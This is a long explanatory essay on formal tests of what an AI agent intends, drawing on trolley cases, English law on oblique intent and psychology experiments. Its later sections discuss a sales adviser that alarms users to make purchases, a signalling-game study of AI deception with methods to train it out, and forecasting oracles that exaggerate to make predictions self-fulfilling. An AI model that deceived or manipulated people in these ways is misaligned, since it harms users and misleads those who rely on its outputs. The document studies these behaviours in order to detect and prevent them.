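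Nobody writes down a neural network's variables, but its behaviour can provide some evidence of them. Suppose the trolley agent gets a second lever that also lowers a cushion, so that the trolley stops against the man without killing him, and this lever carries a penalty of 0.3 instead of 0.1. With the utilities above, an agent that separates the hit from the death would use the second lever, which is worth 4.7 rather than 3.9, so choosing that lever shows that the agent draws the distinction. An agent that lumps the two together would use the first lever because its penalty is lower. But an agent that separates them and gives the death no negative utility would do the same, so choosing the first lever does not show that the agent fails to draw the distinction.

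Evidence from inside the network could help with the second case. Researchers could test whether the network represents the two effects differently, and whether changing one representation but not the other changes the network's choice. Finding different representations would not be enough on its own. A language model that can explain the difference between being hit and being killed represents the distinction somewhere, much as Bennett's daydreaming bomber does, but it may not use the distinction in a particular decision.

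Mentioning an effect to the system can also change what one is trying to measure. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did so. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. On a naive reading, the change suggests that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, but Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the extra sentence named it, in which case the test added a variable to the model. Or it may have understood the text from the start and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4.

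An auditor who is unsure whether to model a harm and its cause as one variable or two can often get around the problem by running the calculation both ways. If the harm counts as intended when the two are merged but unintended when they are separate, the agent is relying on something that causes the harm. That is worth reporting whichever variables the network uses.

### The student who wants a job

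In the loop case, the choice of variables determines whether a harm closely tied to the means counts as intended. That choice can also exclude something the agent plainly wants from the intended effects. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student decides whether to study for an exam. Studying has a utility of −1 and leads to good grades, which lead to a job. The grades and the job have a utility of 10 each, so her total utility is 19 if she studies and 0 if she doesn't.

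If good grades were guaranteed without studying, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20, so the grades meet the condition on their own. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, which is less than 19. Guaranteeing both also gives 20, but the pair is not minimal because the grades alone are enough. Under definition 4.4, the student therefore intends to get good grades but does not intend to get a job, even though the grades are a means to the job. This does not violate means-end consistency, which requires only that an agent who intends an end also intends the means.

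Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix the model by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the student gets from good grades. The accomplishment and the job are together worth 20, and neither by itself is enough to make not studying as good as studying, so both are intended. The grades still pass the test by themselves. The fix depends on moving the value of 10 from the grades to the accomplishment. If the student values the grades themselves and not the accomplishment, guaranteeing the accomplishment and the job makes not studying worth only 10, and the job still doesn't count as intended.

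Definition 6 can produce the same repair without a new psychological variable, because the guaranteed effects can include utility nodes. Neither paper works out the exam case under that definition, but the calculation gives studying a value of 19 in both columns.

| Guaranteed without studying | One pooled utility node | Separate utility nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 20 | 20 |
| Job | 10 | 10 |
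| Utility from the grades | (no such node) | 10 |
| Utility from the grades, and the job | (no such node) | 20 |

With separate utility nodes, the set in the last row is minimal and contains the job, so the student intends to get the job. With one pooled utility node, any set that contains the job and reaches 19 also contains either the grades or the utility node. Either of these is enough alone, so the set is not minimal and the student does not intend to get the job. Yet both models describe the same student, with the same preferences and the same behaviour in every circumstance.

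Separate utility nodes seem the better convention, since they record what the agent values and not just the total. They also seem safe in the loop case, where giving the five lives and the man's life separate nodes does not make his death intended. This is because guaranteeing something the agent dislikes never brings the alternative's utility closer to that of the chosen action in that case. But for a trained system, the reward is often a single number, and someone has to decide how to divide it.

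### When a welcome by-product becomes intended

Agents often get something they like from an act that they would have performed anyway. Whether such a bonus counts as intended depends on the cost of the act. Let an act cost c more than the alternative and produce two separate effects, a main one worth m and a bonus worth b. The alternative produces neither, and m is greater than c, so the main effect is reason enough to act. The quantities to compare are:

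```
The act                                        m + b − c
The alternative, main effect guaranteed        m
The alternative, bonus guaranteed              b
The alternative, both guaranteed               m + b
```

Guaranteeing the main effect is enough if m ≥ m + b − c, which simplifies to b ≤ c. In that case, only the main effect is intended. If b is greater than c, both effects must be guaranteed, so the bonus is intended too. Guaranteeing the bonus alone is never enough, because m is greater than c.

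In the fork version of the adviser, the purchase is worth 10 and sending the alarming message subtracts 1. If the program also gained 0.5 from the user's anxiety, the alarming message would be worth 9.5. The plain message with the purchase guaranteed is worth 10, so the anxiety is incidental. If the gain were 2, the alarming message would be worth 11. The plain message would then be at least as good only if both effects were guaranteed, so the program intends the anxiety. The removal test has the same threshold, a gain of 1, if it removes sets of effects, apart from ties.

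The published definitions already rely on this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a trolley case in which the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. On their definition, the agent who pulls the lever intends both to kill him and to save the five, which they call the desired result. If each life counts as one unit and pulling the lever subtracts 0.1, his death is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to the agent, far above the threshold.

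As the utility an agent gives up by acting approaches zero, so does the threshold, and every effect the agent welcomes counts as intended. A software agent may give up almost no utility by sending one message rather than another, so a gain of 0.001 from the user's anxiety would count as intended alongside a sale worth 10.

That result reflects something real about the program's preferences, though it looks like a fault because the program would send the alarming message for the sale alone. Suppose a trolley agent dislikes the man on the side track so much that his death adds 0.2 to the agent's utility, and pulling the lever to save the five subtracts 0.1. It seems harsh to say that this agent intends the death. Yet if the five were already safe, the same agent would pull the lever just to kill the man, for a net gain of 0.1. A person with scruples would not, but then 0.2 would be the wrong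 number for that person. For an agent that really does maximise this utility function, the verdict indicates that it would go on causing the harm after it had achieved its main goal.

The dependence on cost is harder to defend. Keeping the purchase at 10 and the bonus from anxiety at 0.5, the verdict changes twice as the alarming message becomes more expensive:

| Extra cost of the alarming message | Its utility | Plain message, purchase guaranteed | Plain message, anxiety guaranteed | Anxiety intended? |
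|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.3 | 10 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | No |
| 10.2 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 | Yes |

At a cost of 0.2, the program would send the message for the anxiety alone. At 10.2, the sale alone is worth less than the cost, and the program sends the message only because the anxiety adds enough value to exceed it. At a cost of 1, the anxiety is neither sufficient nor necessary for sending the message. Sufficiency and necessity explain every verdict when there are only two effects, but they do not cover larger combinations, such as Alice's three reasons for giving to charity, where no single benefit was either sufficient or necessary.

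A company could therefore turn an intended effect into an incidental one by slightly penalizing its program for alarming messages, even though the program would send the same messages and gain as much from anxiety as before. Modellers can do this by accident. In the diagrams of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, for example, the size of the small penalty for departing from the default determines which by-products count as intended.

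A different problem arises when the chosen action costs slightly less than the alternative. Suppose the alarming message is free, the plain one costs 0.1 and anxiety brings no bonus. Even with the purchase guaranteed, the plain message is worth only 9.9, compared with 10 for the alarming one. Unless the model has a variable for the saving, no set of guaranteed effects can make up the difference, so under definition 4.4 the program does not intend even the sale. If the cost has its own utility node, definition 6 gives the sensible answer that the program intends both to make the sale and to save the 0.1.

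## Foreseen side effects in law and in everyday judgment

A 2015 report by the Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance money. He has nothing against the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Ashton assigns values to the outcomes. The payout is worth 100 to the man, and going shopping instead of planting the bomb is worth 1. The deaths have a negative value, taken here to be −20.

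| What the owner does | What is guaranteed | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plants the bomb | Nothing | 80 |
| Goes shopping | Nothing | 1 |
| Goes shopping | The payout | 101 |
| Goes shopping | The deaths | −19 |
| Goes shopping | The payout and the deaths | 81 |

Guaranteeing the payout is enough to make shopping the better choice, so minimality excludes the deaths. The removal test gives the same result, because the owner would plant the bomb even more readily (100 against 1) if the passengers were going to survive. The minimality result depends on comparing the pair, payout and deaths, with every smaller set. Ashton's restatement of definition 4.4 checks only smaller sets that still contain the effect in question. Taken literally, it would make the deaths intended, because guaranteeing the pair makes shopping the better choice and guaranteeing the deaths alone does not.

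Hardly anyone would accept "I only wanted the money" as a defence to murder, and English law doesn't have to accept it either.

### Oblique intent

The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) explains that murder currently requires an intention to kill or to cause grievous (really serious) bodily harm. If "intention" covered only purposes, the plane owner would not be a murderer. Lawyers cover such cases with the category of oblique intent. Jeremy Bentham coined the phrase for a hunter who shoots at a stag knowing he is just as likely to hit King William II. The modern category is narrower, because foreseeing an even chance of the result is not enough.

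The leading case is *R v Woollin*, which the House of Lords decided in 1998. Woollin lost his temper and threw his baby son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge let the jury convict him of murder if he had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The Lords thought this test too broad and reduced the conviction to manslaughter. Under the direction they approved, a jury may find the necessary intention only if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this. The direction permits the jury to find intention but does not clearly require it to.

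American law often distinguishes intending a result from foreseeing it. The Model Penal Code, which many states have adopted at least in part, separates acting "purposely" from acting "knowingly". People act knowingly if they are aware that a result is practically certain.

English law treats a harmful means as directly intended, so it needs no special category. Ashton cites a 1960 case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his further aim. The guarantee test gives the same result, since he could have kept his money if the mayor had been certain to take a bribe anyway.

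In a consultation that closed on 30 September 2026, the Law Commission provisionally proposed to split murder into two offences. First-degree murder, killing with the intention to kill, would carry a mandatory life sentence. For second-degree murder, killing with the intention to cause serious injury, the judge could choose a lesser sentence. Both offences would still rest on intention, so the rule about foreseen side effects could determine whether someone like the plane owner must receive a life sentence.

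Oblique intent can be understood as a rule about liability rather than a finding about the owner's mind. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been a simple report of inner states. It is a tool for allocating blame and managing risk, they argue, and courts routinely infer it, impute it or even treat it as a fiction. If that is right, the counterfactual definitions don't contradict the law in the plane case, because they identify why the owner planted the bomb, and under the law that reason does not excuse him.

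### Nearly certain, given what?

Ashton adds oblique intent to both the 2015 and the 2018 definitions. Suppose an agent performs an act intending some result R. The agent obliquely intends a separate side effect S if either of these holds, for a threshold C between 0 and 1:

```
(a)  Pr(S, given the act)          >  C
(b)  Pr(S, given the act and R)    >  C
```

The law's "virtual certainty" suggests a threshold close to 1, such as 0.99. If the bomb is certain to explode and kill everyone, both probabilities are 1, so the owner obliquely intends the deaths.

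Clause (b) matters when the plan will probably fail. Without it, a bomber could avoid a finding of oblique intent by using a less reliable bomb. In Ashton's example, the owner's bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. With the numbers above, planting it is still worth 0.015 × 80 = 1.2, slightly more than shopping. The probability that the passengers die is only 0.015, so clause (a) does not apply. But if the owner gets what he wants, the plane has exploded and the passengers are dead, so the probability in clause (b) is 1 and that clause applies.

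The same reasoning appears in earlier proposals for English law, where the test is what the defendant knew would happen "if he were to succeed in his purpose". It also fits the treatment of direct intent, under which a defendant intends the result he aims at even if he is unlikely to achieve it. The Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge has no clause about the defendant succeeding in his purpose.

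Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold the owner to account differently, by separating blame from intention. Their degree of blameworthiness starts with how much more likely the act makes an outcome than some alternative would. They reduce it if the alternative would have placed a greater burden on the agent, so that nobody gets much blame for failing to give up their own life to save a stranger. If planting the bomb and going shopping are equally burdensome, the owner's blameworthiness for the deaths is 1 − 0 = 1 with the reliable bomb and 0.015 with the unreliable one. The measure assigns blame for side effects without treating them as intended, but it has nothing like clause (b), so the owner of the unreliable bomb gets almost no blame even if the plane does explode.

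Neither of Ashton's clauses mentions utility. This is a practical advantage, because an auditor may be able to estimate how often a system's outputs harm people without knowing what the system values. The advantage is greater for clause (a), which requires only that the agent intended something. To apply clause (b), the auditor has to know *which* result the agent intended, and that requires the test for direct intent, which depends on the agent's utilities.

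Ashton also rules out obliquely intending the opposite of what one directly intends. Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient who would otherwise certainly die, and the operation saves 1 in 200 such patients. Death has probability 0.995 given the operation, but the surgeon is aiming at survival, so death does not count as obliquely intended.

The exclusion does not cover every rescue. In a case from the legal scholar J. C. Smith, a father throws his child out of a burning house to save the child from certain death, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury. The injury is not the opposite of survival, so under Ashton's definition the father obliquely intends it. If the child died of the injury, the father would have killed with the intent to cause grievous injury, which is one of the two intentions that make a killing murder. Ashton accepts that no theory of intent can settle every case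 and leaves the rest to doctrines such as necessity, which can excuse an intentional act.

The definition does not distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones. Ashton remarks that the plane owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, which is "slightly strange" but not a problem, because the law separately specifies which results are forbidden. In the fork version of the insurance adviser, the user's anxiety is certain to occur as a side effect, so the program obliquely intends it at any threshold.

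The result can depend on whether the test is applied to a single act or to a whole policy. Suppose that each user who receives the alarming message has a 0.5% chance of a panic attack. If the program sends the message to 1,000 people, the probability that at least one of them has an attack is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. With a threshold of 0.99, the program does not obliquely intend a panic attack in any particular user, but in following its policy it obliquely intends that at least one user will have one. Ashton raises the same arithmetic as a difficulty for judging recklessness in automated systems. The problem rarely arises for a human adviser but arises constantly for a program with many users, and a court would have to decide which description of the harm to use.

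Some offences require the narrower, direct kind of intent. Ashton's main example is "spoofing" in financial markets, placing orders with the intent to cancel them in order to mislead other traders. A legitimate trading program might cancel 99.5% of its orders because prices keep moving. At a probability threshold of 0.99, it obliquely intends to cancel each order it places. But it would still place the order if cancellation were impossible, because its aim is to trade. A spoofing program would not, because it would be stuck with an unwanted trade. If oblique intent were enough for this offence, the law would forbid ordinary trading.

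### Seven requirements for algorithms

Algorithms are not legal persons and cannot commit crimes, but Ashton wants a definition of intent that a court could apply to them, partly because an algorithm's intentions may be evidence of its owner's complicity. Ashton first drew twelve requirements from the common law and later reduced them to seven. The table compares them with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition 4.8 (2018) and Ward and colleagues' definition 6 (2024).

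| Requirement | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent foresees that its act can cause the result | Partly | Yes |
| The result may be unlikely | Yes | Mostly |
| The agent's own beliefs settle what is foreseeable and what causes what | Yes | Yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | Yes | With an addition |
| Intending an end includes intending the necessary means | Mostly | Mostly |
| Nearly certain side effects are obliquely intended | No | No |
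| Intending the result of a future act requires commitment to that act | For whole policies | For whole policies |

The 2018 definition meets only part of the first requirement because it can count an agent as intending an outcome beyond its influence, as with the sleeping user. Ward and colleagues cite their theorem on actual causation to show that their definition does better. However, their definition handles unlikely results less well than the 2018 one, as in the case of the skilled marksman who "did not intend" to hit his victim in a gust of wind. Both definitions find intended means in the standard cases but can miss them if the reference set is poorly chosen.

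The two differ most on success. Ashton describes a plane owner whose bomb turns out to be a dud, and another whose bomb is a fake supplied by the police. An English court can convict both owners of attempt, even though the second owner's crime was impossible, because it judges them on the facts as they believed them to be. Definition 4.8 covers both cases because it requires only that the agent gave the result some positive probability.

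Definition 6 specifies what an agent intentionally causes in a particular setting. In the setting where the bomb fails, there is no payout, so the owner has intentionally caused nothing. A small addition would cover this case: an agent acts with the intention of bringing about a result if, in at least one setting of its own model, it would intentionally cause that result. The addition would also cover the owner of the fake bomb, because his model includes settings where it explodes.

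Neither definition includes oblique intent. Ward and colleagues leave it out deliberately, since they set out to capture only direct intent. Ashton's two clauses could be added to either definition just as easily, because the clauses need only an intended result and the probabilities in the model.

The last requirement concerns what lawyers call ulterior intent, the intention to do something later. Under Ashton's definition, there must be a foreseeable future situation in which the agent would act intending to cause the result, and the agent must already be committed to acting that way if the situation arises. A model with one decision can meet this requirement if the decision is the choice of a whole policy. As long as nobody changes the policy after deployment, the program is committed to whatever the policy prescribes in each situation.

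Ashton points out that a program whose policy includes a crime in some rare circumstance would therefore have the necessary intent as soon as its owner switched it on, and might already count as attempting the crime. English law also requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and it is unclear whether deployment would qualify.

### What people infer from a thrown switch

Courts usually leave it to jurors to decide what someone intended, so it matters whether the formal definitions match the judgments of people with no legal training. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 100 participants recruited online, who read about a man called Hank who diverts a runaway trolley from the main track to a side track. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, in 11 combinations. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank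 threw it "in order to kill" the people on the side track, and whether he threw it in order *not* to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to rate whether Hank valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

In every combination, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill, although flipping the switch did both. They most often inferred that he intended to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, and when he sent the trolley towards his brother. If he saved his brother, they concluded that he put loved ones first.

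The researchers' model reproduces this by working backwards from the action. It generates many versions of Hank with different desires, discards those who would not have thrown the switch, and applies the removal test to the rest. With the published settings, 10% of the generated versions want as many deaths as possible. For each track separately, each of the others has a 5% chance of wanting the people on it dead. The model also randomly varies how much each version cares about each group.

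Under these settings, if Hank is a stranger and throws a switch that saves five people but kills one, the probability that he intends to kill is about 8%. If the switch saves one person but kills five, the probability is about 49%, because a Hank who wished everybody well would probably have left it alone.

The model's predictions correlated with the participants' average answers at R = 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and R = 0.95 with three. One of the five parameters sets how much the judgment of permissibility depends on intention relative to the number of lives, and the best fit gave intention a weight of 0.8.

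This is good evidence that people infer intentions by asking what desires would make sense of an action, but much weaker evidence for the removal test. All 11 combinations used the ordinary side track, where the deaths contribute nothing to the rescue, so Hank can intend them only if he wants them for their own sake. A much simpler rule, that people intend whatever they both cause and want, would make almost the same predictions. The new experiment left out the loop track, where hitting the man is a means to the rescue, and the earlier findings on that case concern permissibility rather than intention.

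In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), Fränken and colleagues used a language model to turn causal diagrams into 50 everyday dilemmas. Each had eight versions, which varied whether the harm was a necessary means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether it came from acting or from failing to act. People, GPT-4 and Claude 2 all gave higher ratings of intention and lower ratings of permissibility when the harm was a means. The distinction between the chain (harm as a means) and the fork (harm as a side effect) therefore affects judgments about everyday situations as well as trolley problems.

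### Harming and helping "intentionally"

The wording of the question greatly affects how people answer. Researchers asked the trolley participants what Hank acted *in order to* do, which is close to what the formal definitions describe. Answers follow a different pattern when researchers ask what someone did *intentionally*.

*Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003) describes an experiment in which the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. In the story, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who heard this version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Other participants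 heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said he helped the environment intentionally.

A test based only on the chairman's reasons cannot produce this asymmetry. He starts the program for the profits in both stories and would start it even if it had no effect on the environment, so the harm and the help are both side effects. Ashton's extension doesn't produce the asymmetry either, because if the chairman is certain of the effect, he obliquely intends the help as much as the harm.

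Tadeg Quillien and Tamsin German propose in *A Simple Definition of "Intentionally"* (2021) that people consider an agent to have done something intentionally to the extent that it depended causally on how much the agent wanted it to happen, or not to happen. Their definition concerns whether the effect would change if the agent's attitude changed, whereas the definitions of intention concern whether the agent's choice would change if the effect changed.

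Suppose the profits are worth 10 to the chairman, and a person with ordinary concern for the environment would value helping it at 15 and harming it at −15.

| | Harmful program | Helpful program |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman who doesn't care | 10, starts it | 10, starts it |
| Chairman with ordinary concern | −5, refuses | 25, starts it |
| Actual chairman, no effect on the environment | 10, starts it | 10, starts it |

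The harm happened because the chairman lacked a concern that most people think he should have had, whereas the help would have happened with or without that concern. The help does depend on his attitude in one sense, since a chairman who hated nature would have refused the helpful program. But psychologists have found that when people judge causes, they tend to compare what happened with what would normally have happened, and hating nature is not normal. Quillien and German found that people's judgments of causation and intentional action tracked each other closely, including in stories with unusual causal structures.

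Their definition also gives sensible answers in some of the legal cases. The plane owner kills the passengers intentionally, because a man who cared properly about them would have gone shopping instead. The father at the burning house does not injure his child intentionally, because a father with any normal degree of concern would also have thrown the child out of the house. Ashton's probability threshold cannot distinguish between the two men, because both are certain that they will cause harm.

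The definition's implications for risk are less clear. A driver who speeds and kills a pedestrian might have slowed down if he had cared more, yet most people would call the killing reckless rather than intentional. One could argue that the death depends only weakly on his attitude because speeding seldom kills anyone, but the same argument would weaken the case against the owner of a bomb that explodes only 1.5% of the time.

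The insurance adviser in the fork makes users anxious intentionally under Quillien and German's definition of the everyday word, provided that people think such a program ought to care about its users. If the program had valued each user's calm at 12, the alarming message would have been worth 10 − 1 − 12 = −3, and the program would have sent the plain one. The anxiety is still a side effect under both formal definitions, the removal test and the guarantee test.

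People seem willing to apply such standards to machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer described an agent that knowingly risks causing serious harm, and varied whether it was a human, a group or a robot run by AI. Participants said that the robot was reckless and wanted to do harm about as readily as they said this of the human or the group. Most did not take the option of saying that the robot "knew" of the risk only in a metaphorical sense.

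## Systems that only predict or advise

One proposal for making powerful AI safer is to build an "oracle", a system that only answers questions. An oracle cannot move money or operate machinery, but Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that it still affects the world because people act on its answers. Whether it aims at those effects depends mostly on how its designers score the answers.

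Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a useful example. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the system publishes either "run" or "no run", and it cannot tell which of three conditions the bank is in:

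- **Doomed** (probability 0.3): there will be a run whatever the newspaper publishes.
- **Fragile** (0.6): there will be a run only if the newspaper forecasts one.
- **Sound** (0.1): there will be no run in any case.

A run therefore follows the forecast "run" with probability 0.9 and the forecast "no run" with probability 0.3.

### Rewarding the system for what people do

Suppose the system's owner has bet against the bank, and the system gets a utility of 1 if there is a run. Publishing "run" has an expected utility of 0.9, and publishing "no run" has an expected utility of 0.3. If a run were guaranteed whenever the bank was fragile, "no run" would also have an expected utility of 0.9, so by the guarantee test the system intends the run. Minimality excludes the doomed bank, where the run would have happened anyway, so the system intends exactly the runs that its forecast causes.

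The insurance adviser and the video recommender work in the same way. When a system's reward depends on what the listener does, limiting the system to words doesn't change whether an effect counts as intended.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a signalling game to show how this kind of intention can lead to deception. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It either defends its position or retreats. An opponent sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 if it is not attacked, and another 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

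The defender's best policy is to defend whether it is strong or weak. The opponent then attacks only if it sees a retreat, because a defender that defends is probably strong. The natural alternative is the honest policy of retreating when weak.

| Defender's policy | Utility if strong | Utility if weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
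| Always defend, but the opponent attacks if the defender is weak | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |

If the opponent were guaranteed not to attack, honesty would be the better policy, so the defender intends to prevent an attack. The removal test gives the same result. If defending could not keep the opponent from attacking a weak defender, always defending would be worth 2.7, less than the 2.8 from honesty.

Sahbane and colleagues use this verdict as one of three conditions for deception. The other two are that the opponent has a false belief and that the defender does not share it. They define belief by behaviour. The opponent believes that the defender is strong if the opponent acts as it would after observing strength, and would have acted differently after observing weakness. A weak defender that stands its ground meets all three conditions.

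They then tried two ways of training an honest defender. The first, a path-specific objective, removed the link from the defender's signal to the opponent's decision during training. The defender was then rewarded only for doing what suited its type, so it learned the honest policy. But in a second game, the system's only source of utility was another player's bet on a number that only the system could see, so removing the link left it with nothing to learn from. Many advisers are in this position, since their advice is useful only if people respond to it. The second method, "shielding", kept the link but rejected any policy that met the definition of deception when compared with a known safe policy. It produced honest behaviour in both games, but it had to check every setting, which would be hard in a larger problem.

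### Scoring a forecast after publication

Now suppose the system gets 1 if its forecast comes true and 0 otherwise, whatever happens to the bank. Forecasts can help bring about what they predict, so this design may be less safe than it looks. Moore's law, for example, began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the whole industry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

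The forecast "run" comes true if the bank is doomed or fragile, which has probability 0.9. The forecast "no run" comes true if the bank is fragile or sound, which has probability 0.7. The system therefore publishes "run". Compared with publishing "no run", this raises accuracy by 0.2 but makes a run three times as likely.

The table shows how often each forecast would be right under the different tests.

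| | "Run" is right | "No run" is right |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Run guaranteed wherever "run" would lead to one | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Run prevented in every condition | 0 | 1 |
| Readers ignore the forecast | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The guarantee test implies that the system does not intend the run. If the run were going to happen anyway, "no run" would be a much worse forecast than before. Guaranteeing the run only for a fragile bank doesn't change this result, because "no run" would still be right only for a sound bank.

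The removal test gives the opposite result. If nothing could cause a run, the system would switch to "no run". It would also switch if readers ignored the forecast, since "run" would then be right only 30% of the time. The system also has an instrumental control incentive on the run, because its expected utility would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 if it published "run" but the bank fared as it would have after "no run".

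The tests disagree because the run has value for the system only if the system forecast "run". If it forecast "no run" and a run happens, the system misses a point it would otherwise have had. The guests' help in Kamm's party case is similar, since it has value only if there is a party. In the signalling game, by contrast, avoiding an attack is worth 2 whatever the defender does, so the tests agree.

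### Aiming at the run or at being right

There is a good case that the system aims only at being right. A fragile bank makes either forecast come true, so that condition adds 0.6 to the accuracy of both and gives the system no reason to prefer one. The system publishes "run" only because a doomed bank (0.3) is more likely than a sound one (0.1). If those two probabilities were swapped, it would publish "no run", which an agent that wanted runs would not do. The fragile bank would then survive, and the forecast would again be right 90% of the time.

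Definition 6, which applies the guarantee test setting by setting, supports this reading but has an awkward consequence. Suppose we guarantee the score instead of the run, so that the system is certain to get its point when the bank is doomed. "No run" would then earn a point in every condition, so the system intends to be right about doomed banks. It does not intend to be right about fragile ones, because "no run" would have been right about them too. Under this definition, there is therefore no intended effect when the bank is fragile, although this is the only condition in which the forecast does harm.

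The case that the system aims at the run begins with that harm. Two thirds of the runs that make the forecast come true happen only because of the forecast. Once the system has published "run", it would also gain from anything that caused runs on the remaining banks. A human forecaster who ruined a bank to protect a record of accuracy could hardly call the ruin incidental.

A small change to the example strengthens this argument. Suppose the system can also publish an alarming version of the forecast "run", which makes customers withdraw their money even from a sound bank. This version is always right, so the system chooses it. If a run on the sound bank were guaranteed, the plain version would always be right too, so by the guarantee test the system intends that run. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle that can phrase its answer in many ways may well pick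 a phrasing that makes the answer come true. People who ask about future risks usually want the reverse, a warning that leads someone to prevent the problem.

The system is probably best described as aiming for a match between forecast and outcome, where the run is the outcome. With only two fixed forecasts available, it has no preference between causing a run and avoiding one. Once it can choose how much influence to exert, it will use that influence to make the match closer. As with the polarising recommender, the removal test and the control incentive reveal the risk before anyone has thought of the extra option.

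Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest screening questions in advance by checking whether they are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The bank question fails this test because "no run" is the best guess if the oracle gives no answer, but "run" is the best guess if it does. They write that the worst questions are those where an oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, so that it is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

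A forecast that comes true in this way is not evidence that its source aimed at anything. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people chose between taking one box and taking two, five times, and saw an AI prediction after each round. Some were shown the prediction "two boxes" every time. They adapted to it, and its accuracy rose significantly. A prediction that never changes cannot be a response to its effects, so neither test would find an intended effect here. An observer who looked only at the track record might conclude that the AI was getting better at predicting people.

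### Forecasts with probabilities

Real forecasters usually give a probability rather than a simple "run" or "no run", and this changes the result of the guarantee test. Designers normally reward such forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report the probability they believe. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report has a lower expected score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most of the theory assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, an assumption stated explicitly in a 1956 paper.

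Oesterheld and colleagues drop the assumption. In their own version of the bank example, publishing a probability *p* changes the probability of a run to

```
f(p)  =  p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)
```

Publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% then makes that forecast exactly correct. Oesterheld and colleagues call these self-fulfilling forecasts fixed points and treat them as the honest ones.

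The quadratic score, a strictly proper scoring rule, is twice the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of both stated probabilities. The paper does not calculate the scores for this example.

| Published probability of a run | Probability after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

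No forecast scores better than 100%. It is slightly wrong, but it makes the outcome more predictable, which raises the score by more than the error lowers it. A system that maximises its score will therefore forecast 100%, and the bank will almost certainly fail, even though a forecast of 10% would have been accurate.

This system does intend to affect the run under the guarantee test. If the probability of a run were fixed at 94.6%, publishing "94.6%" would score 0.898 and publishing "100%" would score 0.892, so the exaggerated forecast's only advantage is its effect on readers.

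The same argument works for any strictly proper rule. Let *p* be the published probability and *q* the probability that results, and suppose that *p* scores strictly better than any alternative in practice. With the outcome held at *q*, the best possible report is *q* itself. If *p* and *q* differ, then publishing *q* would beat publishing *p*, and the forecaster intends to affect the outcome under definition 4.4. If they are equal, every other report would score worse, and it does not. So when the forecaster can publish any probability, the guarantee test separates honest forecasters from dishonest ones. (The flat forecast "run" fits this pattern, since a run was indeed the likelier outcome once the newspaper had published it.)

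Honest forecasters of this kind are rare. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% that maximises the expected score almost never equals the probabilities that result from it. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. Together with the argument above, their theorem implies that a score-maximising forecaster that can influence its readers will usually count as intending to do so.

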